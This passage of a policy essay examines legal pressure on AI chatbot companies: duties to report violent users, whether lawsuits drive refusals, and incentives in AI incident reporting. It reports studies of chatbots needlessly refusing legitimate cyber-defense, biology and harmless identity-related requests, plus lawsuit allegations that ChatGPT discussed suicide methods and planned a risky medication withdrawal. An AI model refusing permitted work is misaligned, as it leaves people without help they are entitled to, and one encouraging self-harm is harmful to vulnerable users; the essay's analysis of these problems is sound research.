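Taylor Owen of McGill University, who advises the Canadian government on online safety, answered the privacy objection by pointing out that companies already monitor conversations under rules only they know. Emily Laidlaw, another adviser, supports regulating chatbots but said the government would have to define the threshold "very narrowly". Osman quotes both in *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* (2026).

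Owen's point applies to OpenAI, but not to a company that doesn't screen its users' chats. Jenin Younes, an American civil liberties lawyer, told Al Jazeera that forcing such a company to build a surveillance system was "probably a bridge too far". A duty to report only what a company already knows wouldn't require it to build one, but would give companies a reason not to screen chats.

Much of this dispute is about whether a report is an accusation or one piece of information for police who may have others. A company with only a transcript is badly placed to make an accusation. It needs less certainty to pass on information, but the police must then have the time and records to combine that information with whatever else they have.

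### Therapists and the duty to protect

The families and the province are suing in California, where therapists first acquired a duty to protect people from their patients. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and two months later Poddar killed her.

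In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This might mean warning the potential victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The court based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI may have to persuade a court that a chatbot company has a comparable relationship with its users.

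*Tarasoff* is an awkward precedent for those who want more police reports, because somebody called the police about Poddar, and the officers who talked to him misjudged him.

*Tarasoff, Myth and Reality* (1984), by Daniel Givelber, William Bowers and Carolyn Blitch, surveyed about 2,900 psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers in several American cities about their response to the *Tarasoff* ruling. Most had heard of the ruling, even in states where it had no legal force. Many wrongly believed that it always required them to warn the victim. Therapists in California were more willing than others to give warnings, but the survey found little sign that the ruling had made therapists turn dangerous patients away.

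So a duty can affect people it doesn't bind, and they may follow a simplified version that is stricter than the law. AI companies have lawyers to read the ruling, but a lawyer may also prefer the simple version, since calling the police is easier to defend in court than a judgment about reasonable care. The survey relied on therapists' own accounts of what they did and couldn't show whether their warnings protected anyone.

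California's legislature narrowed therapists' duty in 1985, making them liable only if a patient had made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Therapists could meet the duty by trying to notify both the victim and the police. OpenAI's current criteria are broader because they can cover a user who hasn't named a target.

In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards tried to measure how therapists' duty to warn about violent patients affects homicides. States adopted different versions of the duty at different times, so he could compare changes in their homicide rates with those in other states. He found that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by about 5%. His explanation is that patients who fear exposure hide their violent thoughts or avoid treatment, and therapists may avoid patients who seem dangerous.

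The estimated effect seems too large, though it would count heavily against these laws if it were right. The United States had roughly 20,000 homicides a year when many of the laws were spreading, so a 5% increase would mean about 1,000 extra deaths a year. For the laws to cause that many, a large number of people who went on to kill must have missed effective treatment because of them. The crack cocaine trade also reached different states at different times during those years, and this kind of comparison can't easily separate its effects from those of the laws. The study is better evidence that a duty to warn may do some harm than that it raises homicides by 5%.

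The same mechanism could work on chatbots. When a violent user leaves, the company mainly loses the chance to detect him, rather than the chance to treat him that a therapist would lose. A duty to report would deter some people who only want help from asking for it, and people planning violence would learn to keep quiet.

### New York's reports on dangerous patients

New York's SAFE Act of 2013, a gun control law passed after the Sandy Hook school shooting, is probably the closest precedent for a duty to tell the state about possible violence. Doctors, psychologists, nurses and clinical social workers had to report any patient they judged likely to seriously harm themselves or others. A county official reviewed each report and, if they agreed, sent the patient's name to the state, which checked it against gun permits so that the authorities could suspend any permit the patient held and take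 their guns.

By October 2014, clinicians had made about 41,000 reports, according to the New York Times. County officials approved around 98% of them. After the state removed duplicates, its database held about 34,500 people, of whom 278 (0.8%) had gun permits.

The other 99% of the reports weren't necessarily mistaken. The law covered suicidal patients as well as violent ones, and many may have been in real danger without owning a gun. Most of the state didn't require a permit for a rifle or shotgun, so the check would have missed some gun owners. The list could also stop people from getting a permit later. But the law's most immediate purpose was to find permit holders who shouldn't have guns, and the state collected sensitive information about a very large number of people to find a few.

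Routine may explain the volume of reports better than one-sided liability, since the law protected clinicians from lawsuits whether or not they reported a patient, provided they acted reasonably and in good faith. The test for reporting closely resembled the test for keeping someone in hospital against their will, so a hospital could report nearly every patient it held this way almost automatically. A law can therefore produce too many reports through a broad definition alone, as the Dutch rule on payments to blacklisted countries did.

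The mental hygiene commissioner of Dutchess County told the Times that he scrutinised each name when he first reviewed reports for the county. He then realised that he would probably never meet any of the patients and began approving the reports, sometimes without reading the account of the case. The expert panels proposed for triaging chatbot reports would be in much the same position unless they had the staff, records and authority to find out more.

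### A forecast

Every input below is an assumption. Suppose a billion people use AI chatbots in a year and 1,000 of them are planning violence. Under a duty to report, companies might choose one of two settings.

| Assumed setting | Planners reported, of 1,000 | Planners missed | Harmless users reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 50%, with one false report per 100,000 users | 500 | 500 | 10,000 | 4.8% |
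| Catches 70%, with one false report per 10,000 users | 700 | 300 | 100,000 | 0.7% |

Moving from the first setting to the second catches 200 more planners and adds 90,000 false reports, or 450 for each extra planner. By the threshold rule, the second setting is worth choosing only if missing a planner does at least 450 times as much harm as reporting someone needlessly. In Western Australia and Pennsylvania, there were about ten or twelve unconfirmed reports for each extra confirmed case of child abuse.

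Most people would accept that ratio for a school shooting, but they might not for a plan to beat up a former business partner. The police also have to stop the violence once they know about it, which they failed to do with Poddar. If they stopped one reported plan in five, the second setting would prevent 40 more attacks than the first, with 2,250 extra false reports for each additional attack prevented.

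Precision depends even more on the number of planners, the figure researchers know least about. The next table keeps the two settings and changes only the assumed number.

| Assumed number of planners | Precision at the first setting | Precision at the second setting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 33% | 6.5% |

OpenAI's referral count provides a rough check on the assumed number of false reports. At 200 a quarter, OpenAI makes about 800 referrals a year. If ChatGPT has 800 million users, that is one referral a year per million users, including the correct ones. Even the first setting assumes ten times that rate for false reports alone, so it doesn't describe what OpenAI does now.

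Earlier reporting duties suggest how much a law might increase the number of reports. Reports of sexual abuse nearly quadrupled in Western Australia, and platforms' reports of child sex trafficking rose about twelvefold in two years after the REPORT Act. Similar increases would bring OpenAI's reports to between about 3,000 and 10,000 a year. The upper figure is close to the total at the first setting. Reaching the total at the second setting would take more than a hundredfold increase. That seems unlikely while a person reads each case before the company reports it, but it would be quite possible if companies forwarded flags automatically, as Amazon did with its training data.

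The work for the police may be more manageable than critics fear. If each report took an officer ten hours, the first setting would require about 60 full-time officers worldwide, and the second about 590. However, some forces would get far more than their share of reports, and police would have to respond immediately to any report of an imminent killing. Still, the second setting would burden the 100,000 harmless people reported more than it would burden the police. OpenAI has warned that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families, and Van Dort notes that an unexpected police visit can escalate into serious harm.

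Police records could help to sort the reports, as the Tumbler Ridge case suggests. Suppose that 40% of planners, but only 2% of the harmless people reported, have had recent contact with the police over violence, weapons or a mental health crisis. At the second setting, an officer who looked first at people with such a history would find 280 planners among 2,280 people, a precision of 12%. The officer would get to the other 420 reported planners only later, among 98,000 harmless people. A panel would hardly help if it approved 98% of reports, as New York's counties did.

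Publicity could cancel the benefit of the lower threshold. If 30% of planners stopped confiding in chatbots because they had heard about the duty, companies at the second setting would catch 70% of the remaining 700, or 490 people. That is slightly fewer than the first setting would catch if nobody changed their behaviour, and the second setting would produce ten times as many false reports.

### Replacing the assumptions with data

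Companies and the police could supply better figures for all of these inputs.

| Input | Assumed value | Data that would replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 billion | Companies' yearly counts of people, by country, with duplicate accounts removed |
| Users planning violence | 1,000 | Police and court files on attacks and foiled plots, checked for chatbot use |
| Share of planners caught | 50% or 70% | Among the attackers in those files who used a chatbot, the share whom a company had reported beforehand |
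| False reports per user | 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000 | The outcome of every report, with separate counts for charges, help given, no danger found and person never located |
| Share of reported plans that police stop | 1 in 5 | Follow-up of reported people, compared with similar people whom nobody reported |
| Planners who stop confiding | 30% | Chatbot use by attackers before and after a duty begins |

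For the second row, researchers would have to start from known attackers and work backwards to their conversations. This would miss people who gave up their plans, including any whom a chatbot talked out of them. Reading a random sample of conversations, as the clinicians in the Ash audit did, would not work. If one user in a million is planning violence, checking 10,000 users would give about a 1% chance of finding even one.

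The false reports are easier to measure, because the companies know whom they reported and the police know what they found. The Canadian government has already asked for a review that could help measure them. In March 2026 Solomon told Sam Altman that he wanted OpenAI to go back over every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the federal police (Osman, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, 2026). Judging the same conversations by both the old and new criteria would show how many extra reports the change produces, and the police could later check how many of those were right.

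## Has legal pressure made chatbots refuse more?

OpenAI and Character.AI became stricter, especially with users under 18, after families sued them over teenagers' suicides, and the lawsuits were probably one of the reasons. It is much less clear whether liability explains how often chatbots refuse harmless requests in general, because the largest studies tested models released before most of the lawsuits were filed.

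The best evidence that fear of lawsuits makes people more cautious comes from medicine.

### Doctors and defensive tests

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order a test or treatment mainly to protect themselves from a lawsuit. This is hard to measure because nearly every patient can sue. In the American military, however, service members on active duty can't sue over treatment by military doctors in a base hospital. Their families and retired personnel can sue over treatment in the same hospital, and everyone can sue if the military sends them to a civilian hospital.

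Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used this difference to estimate what the threat of a lawsuit does. They studied hospital inpatients, drawing on the records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. Their estimate can be written as

effect of immunity = (*A*<sub>on</sub> − *A*<sub>off</sub>) − (*N*<sub>on</sub> − *N*<sub>off</sub>)

where *A* is the average amount of care for active-duty patients, on and off base, and *N* is the same for patients who can sue in either place. Subtracting the second difference removes whatever makes military hospitals unlike civilian ones for all their patients. As a further test, the researchers looked at closures of base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients to hospitals they could sue.

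By both methods, patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less care. They also had 22% fewer diagnostic tests, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). The researchers found no sign that these patients were more likely to die or return to hospital, though they didn't consider this conclusive. Much of the extra testing of patients who could sue was apparently of little use, as one would expect if liability had made doctors too quick to order tests.

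Military doctors are more likely than other doctors to earn a salary, so they gain less from ordering more tests, and their active-duty patients are unusually healthy. The effect could therefore be larger or smaller elsewhere. In the interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, the researchers said that defensive medicine was real but added only a limited amount to American health spending.

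Milder legal changes seem to do less. Texas, Georgia and South Carolina made malpractice cases over emergency care much harder to win by requiring patients to prove gross negligence. *The Impact of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (2014) compared those states with their neighbours from 1997 to 2011, using a 5% sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. It looked at scans, charges and hospital admissions in each state, and found no reduction in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was Georgia, where charges per visit fell by 3.6%.

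*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a review of more than 100 findings on malpractice reform, found mixed evidence on medical tests. One study found that caps on damages and some other reforms reduced X-ray orders, while another found that caps on damages for pain and suffering increased spending on scans. The evidence was clearer for other kinds of care, except obstetrics. Caps on damages for pain and suffering generally reduced the amount of that care without making patients worse off. A hospital association paid for the review, though its finding on tests isn't one hospitals would have hoped for.

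One likely reason for the difference is that military immunity removes the lawsuit, while a reform only makes it cheaper or harder to win. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that 31% of American doctors have faced a malpractice suit and that more than 70% of them paid nothing. But even a failed suit takes up a doctor's time, causes stress and damages their reputation. An AI company may likewise remain cautious even when its lawyers expect to win.

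The review also separates two kinds of defensive medicine. A doctor may do too much, such as ordering a needless scan, or may avoid risky procedures and patients. A chatbot that adds a helpline number to an ordinary answer causes a small nuisance, much like a needless scan. A chatbot that refuses to answer is closer to a doctor who turns a patient away. Frakes and Gruber mainly measured excess care, so their reassuring result about patients' health is weak evidence about the harm from refusals.

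### Websites and removed posts

Websites resemble chatbots more closely, because they too can avoid liability by suppressing content. Studies of what websites remove also test the theory of collateral censorship.

American copyright law protects a website from most liability for its users' copying if it promptly removes material when a copyright owner complains. A site therefore risks more by ignoring a valid complaint than by obeying a bad one. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2017) found many complaints of doubtful validity, some sent by software and some by people. They estimated that 28.4% of 108 million requests, nearly all aimed at Google's search engine, raised clear questions about their validity. In 4.2% of the requests, the material wasn't at the address given, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*.

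These are errors by the people who complain. They show how much lawful material a site would remove if it obeyed every request, but not how much Google removed. According to a critique on a University of Akron blog, the researchers also examined only 1,826 of the requests, all from six months in 2013, and didn't fully explain how they chose them.

This literature as a whole also has a gap in its data on how often sites fail to remove posts they should. In a survey of studies on over-removal, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) noted that many of the researchers had a particular interest in protecting free expression. It hoped for more data on such failures from people harmed by unlawful posts.

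Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) is a closer example of one-sided liability. From January 2018, large social networks faced fines of up to €50 million for failing to remove unlawful posts promptly after a complaint, but no fine for removing lawful ones. Critics expected them to delete posts before properly checking whether they were unlawful.

The networks rejected most complaints. In the first half of 2018, YouTube acted on 27% of the items that users reported under the law, Facebook on 21% and Twitter on 11%, according to figures collected by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. The Counter Extremism Project, which campaigns against extremist material, concluded that the law had not forced platforms to take posts down without checking them. HateAid, which supports victims of online abuse, suspected that platforms were still removing too little.

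Many removals can be mistaken even when the removal rate is low. If only 5% of the posts reported to Twitter had been unlawful, more than half of its removals would have been wrong. Complaints ranged from 1,704 at Facebook to about 265,000 at Twitter, a difference that can hardly reflect the amount of hatred on each. Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, argued that the companies' reports were not a suitable basis for improving the law.

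*An Assessment of Social Media Content Removal in France, Germany, and Sweden*, from The Future of Free Speech, found that between 87.5% and 99.7% of deleted comments on Facebook and YouTube were legal. But the people who run a page or channel can delete comments too, and platforms have always removed lawful posts that break their own rules. The figure therefore can't show how many comments the platforms deleted out of fear of a fine.

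In the best study of NetzDG, *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) used software to score Germans' tweets about refugees for toxicity, roughly the share of people who would find a tweet offensive. They compared users who had been among the most toxic quarter before the law with everyone else. After the fines began, the toxicity of the first group's tweets fell by 19%. The researchers could see only tweets that had not been deleted, so the fall reflects both deletions and greater restraint by users.

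They found no evidence that people had withdrawn from controversial subjects or were talking more about censorship. Using web traffic from several countries, they estimated that the law increased the number of visitors to the affected platforms by 8.1%. Large-scale deletion of lawful posts would probably have changed some of these results, but the study didn't count mistaken deletions. Müller and Schwarz, who co-wrote the study, later acknowledged in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (2025) that removing posts may distort discussion, and they recommended clear and narrow rules.

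Liability can make professionals and companies more cautious, but the size of the effect varies a lot. The threat of a fine made German platforms stricter without causing the mass deletion critics had predicted.

### After the suicide lawsuits

Character.AI lets users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages but no one intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility.

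| Date | Lawsuits, laws and inquiries | Companies' changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces stricter filters for minors |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI (26 August) | OpenAI announces reminders to take breaks (4 August) |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission questions seven chatbot companies; bereaved parents testify in the Senate (16 September) | OpenAI announces age prediction and limits on teenagers' chats (16 September) |
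| October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243 (13 October) | OpenAI says it will relax its rules for adults (14 October) and describes new mental-health training (27 October); Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for minors (29 October) |
| November 2025 | Families and users file seven more suits against OpenAI | Character.AI's ban takes effect |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect | OpenAI begins rolling out age prediction (20 January) |

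OpenAI's largest change for teenagers came three weeks after the Raines sued. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025), the company's chief executive set out different rules for adults and minors. ChatGPT should help an adult write a story in which a character dies by suicide, but it should not discuss suicide or self-harm with a teenager, even for creative writing. If a teenager seemed suicidal, OpenAI would try to reach the parents, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent.

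To apply those rules, OpenAI has to know which users are teenagers, and many haven't given their age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the company estimates age from signals such as how old the account is, when the user is active and any age they gave. If the system is unsure, the user gets the under-18 version, which restricts content including violent role play, gore and depictions of self-harm. An adult placed there by mistake can regain full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company.

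OpenAI deliberately accepts that the system will mistake some adults for minors, but it hasn't said how often this happens. If ChatGPT has 720 million adult users and the system misjudges 1% of them, 7.2 million adults have to prove their age before ChatGPT will help them with a crime novel. Most could do so in a few minutes, but some won't want to send a picture of their face, and others will never find out why ChatGPT refused.

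Altman's stated reasons were that minors need significant protection from a powerful new technology and that experts had advised the company. He didn't mention the lawsuit. The timing suggests that the lawsuit mattered, especially since Adam Raine's father testified in the Senate on the day the post appeared. But a hearing is political as well as legal pressure, and the company had begun announcing mental-health measures three weeks before the suit. It is also reasonable to think that people at OpenAI were horrified by the boy's death and would have changed the rules anyway.

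Character.AI went further than OpenAI by refusing minors a whole type of conversation. The company explicitly linked the change to questions from regulators, and also to news reports about what teenagers might encounter. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed to settle several of the cases.

### What OpenAI said about being too strict

On 14 October 2025, Altman came unusually close to admitting that ChatGPT had been refusing too much. He wrote that OpenAI had made it "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful or enjoyable to many users who had no such problems. The company would now relax the restrictions in most cases, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI* (2025). The technology site Gizmodo noted that users had complained of a "lobotomized"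 ChatGPT and connected the earlier restrictions with the death of a teenager, but Altman cited only the seriousness of mental health issues.

This announcement does not fit well with a simple theory of one-sided liability. OpenAI promised adults more freedom seven weeks after the Raines sued and one day after the governor signed SB 243. Customer complaints apparently influenced the company. Senator Josh Hawley thought the company had never been strict. He asked whether being "pretty restrictive" was why ChatGPT had been recommending that children harm themselves, Sherwood News reported.

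Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported results from new mental-health training that more than 170 clinicians had worked on. In test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the August version. OpenAI deliberately made these tests hard, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

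OpenAI trained the model to do more than refuse. In one of its examples, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. ChatGPT tells him plainly that this can't happen, offers calming exercises, suggests people he could talk to and carries on the conversation. The figures don't show how often the new version treats healthy users as if they were in crisis.

OpenAI wrote in a footnote that it has "to tolerate some false positives" to detect enough of the unsafe conversations, but it did not give a false-positive rate. It estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be 1.2 million people if ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users. As a rough illustration, a classifier that detected 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 1.08 million people correctly and 800,000 wrongly, so about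 57% of its flags would be correct. In the earlier example, which used the same error rates but a much rarer danger, fewer than one flag in 100 was correct.

Detecting a crisis is therefore easier than predicting violence, and mistakes usually have less serious consequences. However, OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates a lot. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so some of the apparent errors in any such system will be cases on which experts disagree.

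### How often chatbots refuse harmless requests

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) is the largest recent comparison. It tested 21 publicly downloadable models on harmless and harmful prompts from four standard collections, using other language models to judge more than seven million answers. The results below come from a collection whose harmless prompts look dangerous.

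| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Harmful answers and needless refusals were almost uncorrelated across all 21 models. Airavata did poorly on both and Qwen did well on both, so a developer that fears liability for harmful answers doesn't have to accept many needless refusals. But lowering the threshold for refusing is quicker than building a better model, so liability may still lead to more refusals in the short run.

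These percentages don't measure how often chatbots refuse harmless prompts in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts that are easy to misread. Meta's Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts in this collection, 4.2% in a second and 2.8% in a third, which consists of ordinary text about different groups of people.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 real requests to three chatbots. American students made them while defending computer networks against professional hackers in an annual national competition. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. The researchers also counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals, so the share of outright refusals was lower.

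The models refused some of the most useful requests most often, including 43.8% of those about making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software. They refused none about reading logs. Words such as "exploit" and "payload" made refusal 2.7 times as likely. The models also refused students more often when they explained that they were defenders or that the competition was authorized (21.8%) than when they didn't (11.6%). When the researchers removed the explanations from those prompts, the rate fell to 13.7%.

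Attackers also say they have permission, and a chatbot can't check, so there is some reason to distrust the claim. The result suggests that a company could reduce false alarms by verifying who its professional users are. Attackers can switch to a model without safeguards, so some refusals burden only the people defending the network.

Biologists meet similar obstacles. In *BioFirewall*, Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) asked several chatbots whether biological sequences were hazardous. Although this is a legitimate screening task, Claude Opus 4.8 declined to judge 18 of 100 harmless sequences, and Claude Sonnet 5 declined 37. Both models are recent, but most biologists don't ask chatbots whether a raw sequence is dangerous, so these rates may not apply to their usual questions.

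The same researchers built their own rule-based screening tool for genome-editing plans, and it refused none of 288 legitimate plans. If the true refusal rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no refusals in *n* independent plans is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 288 plans, that chance falls to 5% when *r* is 1.03%, so the true rate is probably below that. But the plans came from only three templates, and 280 of them were copies of one template with a different gene filled in. Counting each template as one plan gives *n* = 3 and raises the upper limit to 63.2%, so the tool could still refuse most of what biologists would really ask it.

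The most informative figures on filters in everyday use come from a company's own traffic. Anthropic's researchers reported in early 2025 that a classifier against help with chemical and biological weapons would raise the share of ordinary conversations Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. A version they described in January 2026 refused 0.05% of traffic. Almost all traffic is harmless, so its false-alarm rate was close to one in 2,000. False alarms fell because the classifier had improved, even as legal pressure on the industry grew. But no family had sued over a biological weapon, so the company had no comparable lawsuit as a reason to lower this classifier's threshold.

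### Eleven million banned accounts

Bans are much rarer than refusals but harder on the user. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.37% |

Neither of the last two figures is necessarily Anthropic's error rate. There were 42,000 mistaken bans if every mistaken ban led to a successful appeal, and about 1.2 million if the users who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did. The true number may lie between these two or outside them.

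People who appeal aren't a random sample of those who were banned. Someone who opened hundreds of accounts to send spam has little reason to appeal, which would make mistakes rarer among the majority who don't. But an innocent user may also give up, switch to ChatGPT or open another account instead of appealing. Reviewers can wrongly lift a ban or wrongly uphold one, and the second is more likely if the company would rather lose a customer than restore a dangerous one. Some appeals will also concern bans from the previous half-year, and some people banned in June will have appealed in July.

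The total also combines bans made for different reasons. Anthropic bans people for dangerous conversations, for breaking its terms of service, and for using Claude from a country where it isn't available. A ban based on location can be correct even if the user did nothing harmful. Since the company doesn't break down the bans by reason, outsiders can't tell how many came from safety classifiers, let alone whether liability has increased that number.

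Anthropic could answer most of this by having an independent reviewer check a random sample of 2,000 bans, whether or not the users had appealed, and publishing the results for each ban reason. This would give an error rate for bans with a margin of about two percentage points.

### Other reasons for a chatbot to refuse

The cyber defenders used models from 2024, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had trained before the Raines sued, so the suicide lawsuits can't have caused those refusals. The companies may already have feared liability for users' hacking, but the pattern of refusals looks more like a side effect of training.

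Campbell and colleagues tried to predict which requests the chatbots would refuse. Predictions from a list of suspicious words and claims of permission scored 0.572, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions from a numerical representation of each request's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have learned to avoid anything that resembles their examples of harmful requests, and a question about how an attack works resembles them whether an attacker or a defender asks it.

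Other refusals would make no sense as legal precautions. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3-8B refused a message from a user who said they were proud to be Jewish and loved their people, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. That refusal doesn't protect Meta from any lawsuit and might offend someone. A related model, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. The models probably refused because Meta, worried about hateful answers, had trained them on many hateful prompts about Jews and too few friendly ones.

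Differences between developers don't follow legal risk very closely either. Airavata, a small Hindi-language model from India, had the highest refusal rate, though its developers had little reason to worry about American lawsuits. Meta's models did refuse more than the Chinese ones, which fits the legal explanation, since American families can easily sue Meta. But each model family's refusal patterns stayed much the same from one generation to the next, which suggests lasting choices about training.

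Reputation is another possible reason, but it is difficult to separate from liability because lawsuits also attract news coverage. Gizmodo's readers learned about ChatGPT's behaviour from the same allegations that lawyers had put before a court. A company might tighten its rules to reassure parents, advertisers or its own staff, even if it expected to win the case.

A study like that of Frakes and Gruber could separate some of these causes. Researchers would put the same harmless questions to versions of ChatGPT from before and after August 2025. Some would involve suicide, such as requests for help with a novel or a eulogy, and others would involve subjects that nobody had sued over. They would repeat the test on a chatbot whose developer hadn't been sued. If refusals rose only for suicide, and mostly at OpenAI, the lawsuits would be a likely cause, but so would the bad publicity they brought.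 The existing studies each measured refusals at only one point in time, so they can't show whether legal pressure increased them.

### People in crisis

Much of the worry about liability is that chatbots will stop helping the people who need them most. Someone who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts may be doing so because nobody else is awake, or because they're ashamed to tell a person. If the chatbot replies with a phone number and ends the conversation, they may not call. Ending the conversation is still legally safer for the company, because it leaves no long transcript for a lawyer to read to a jury, and it is hard to prove that a refusal contributed to a death.

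Some of the legal pressure is explicitly for chatbots to refuse more. The Raines asked the court to order OpenAI to end conversations automatically when users discuss methods of suicide or self-harm. Altman's rule for teenagers is a partial step in the same direction, since it stops ChatGPT from helping a 16-year-old write about a friend's death, even if the teenager is grieving rather than at risk.

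The families allege that ChatGPT was actively making things worse, so they can answer that lawyers didn't silence a good listener. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter to kill herself (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced three further suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Courts haven't ruled on these claims, but OpenAI's own tests support part of the argument. OpenAI raised the share of good responses from 77% to 91% within about ten weeks, so the model it had been releasing had considerable room for improvement.

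On this evidence, liability may well have corrected a safeguard that was too weak, at least for adults. In October 2025, OpenAI described training meant to keep people talking while pointing them to help, which is better than refusing or going along with what they say. For teenagers, it also added blunter restrictions, but it hasn't published anything that shows whether these protect more young people than they turn away.

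Lawsuits are spreading to subjects where refusals could do more harm. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for her to come off her anti-seizure medicine, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. OpenAI could respond narrowly, by having ChatGPT refuse to plan withdrawal from drugs that are dangerous to stop, and explain why a doctor needs to supervise it. It could instead have ChatGPT refuse all questions about doses. That would be simpler to defend in court, but ChatGPT would then not tell a parent how much paracetamol to give a feverish child.

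## Would AI incident reporting bring too many reports or too few?

Experience with data breaches and car crashes suggests that AI incident reporting duties will bring many reports about minor or obvious events and too few about embarrassing or uncertain ones. Unlike a misuse report, which is about a user's conduct, an incident report gives a regulator evidence against the company that writes it. It can lead to an investigation, a lawsuit or bad press, so a company may prefer not to report an incident even if the law penalizes that.

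### When a report costs more than a fine

Suppose an incident will cost a company *R* in investigations, lawsuits and lost customers if the regulator learns of it. If the company reports the incident, it loses *R* for certain. If it stays silent, there is a chance *q* that the incident comes out anyway, and then the company loses *R* and also pays a penalty *F* for not reporting. Reporting is cheaper when

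*q* > *R* / (*R* + *F*)

The table applies this rule to two made-up incidents, using the maximum penalties under California's SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The EU row assumes a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue.

| Incident | Loss if it comes out | Maximum penalty for silence | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, California | $100,000 | $1 million | 9% |
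| Serious, California | $50 million | $1 million | 98% |
| Serious, EU | $50 million | $600 million | 8% |

A small fixed penalty is therefore enough to make companies report minor incidents, but not the serious ones that regulators most want to hear about. Companies have less incentive to hide a serious incident than the table suggests, because serious harm is harder to hide and a company caught hiding it loses more trust. SB 53 also lets the public report incidents, which makes discovery more likely.

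The wording of the duty matters most in doubtful cases. A company will report events that a vague definition might cover if reporting is a small burden, but if the burden is large, its lawyers will look for a reason why the event doesn't qualify. A short deadline leads to more false alarms and incomplete reports. Confidentiality reduces the burden of reporting by keeping the incident out of the newspapers, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to notice what a company left out.

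### Data breaches

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018, when the United Kingdom was still a member. It requires an organisation that leaks or loses personal data to tell its regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Reports to the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), rose from 3,311 in 2017/18 to 13,840 the following year, according to ITPro's *Businesses more reliant on ICO as data breach reports explode*.

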